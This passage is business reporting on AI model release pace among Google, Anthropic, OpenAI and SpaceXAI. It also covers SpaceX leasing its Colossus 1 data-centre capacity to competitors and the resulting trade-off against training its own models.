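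SpaceXAI's rivals are also releasing models quickly. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis described Google as still accelerating, with Gemini 4 Neon following Gemini 4 Carbon. Between July and November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released at least four new models or model families, while SpaceXAI released three.

In May, SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic access to Colossus 1, one of its data centres, and Axios reported in July that it was leasing computing capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. Axios noted that SpaceXAI might eventually have to choose between that income and training its own models. A base model that needs many times the computing of a routine update makes the choice harder, because to catch up, SpaceXAI would have to use capacity that it could otherwise lease to its competitors.
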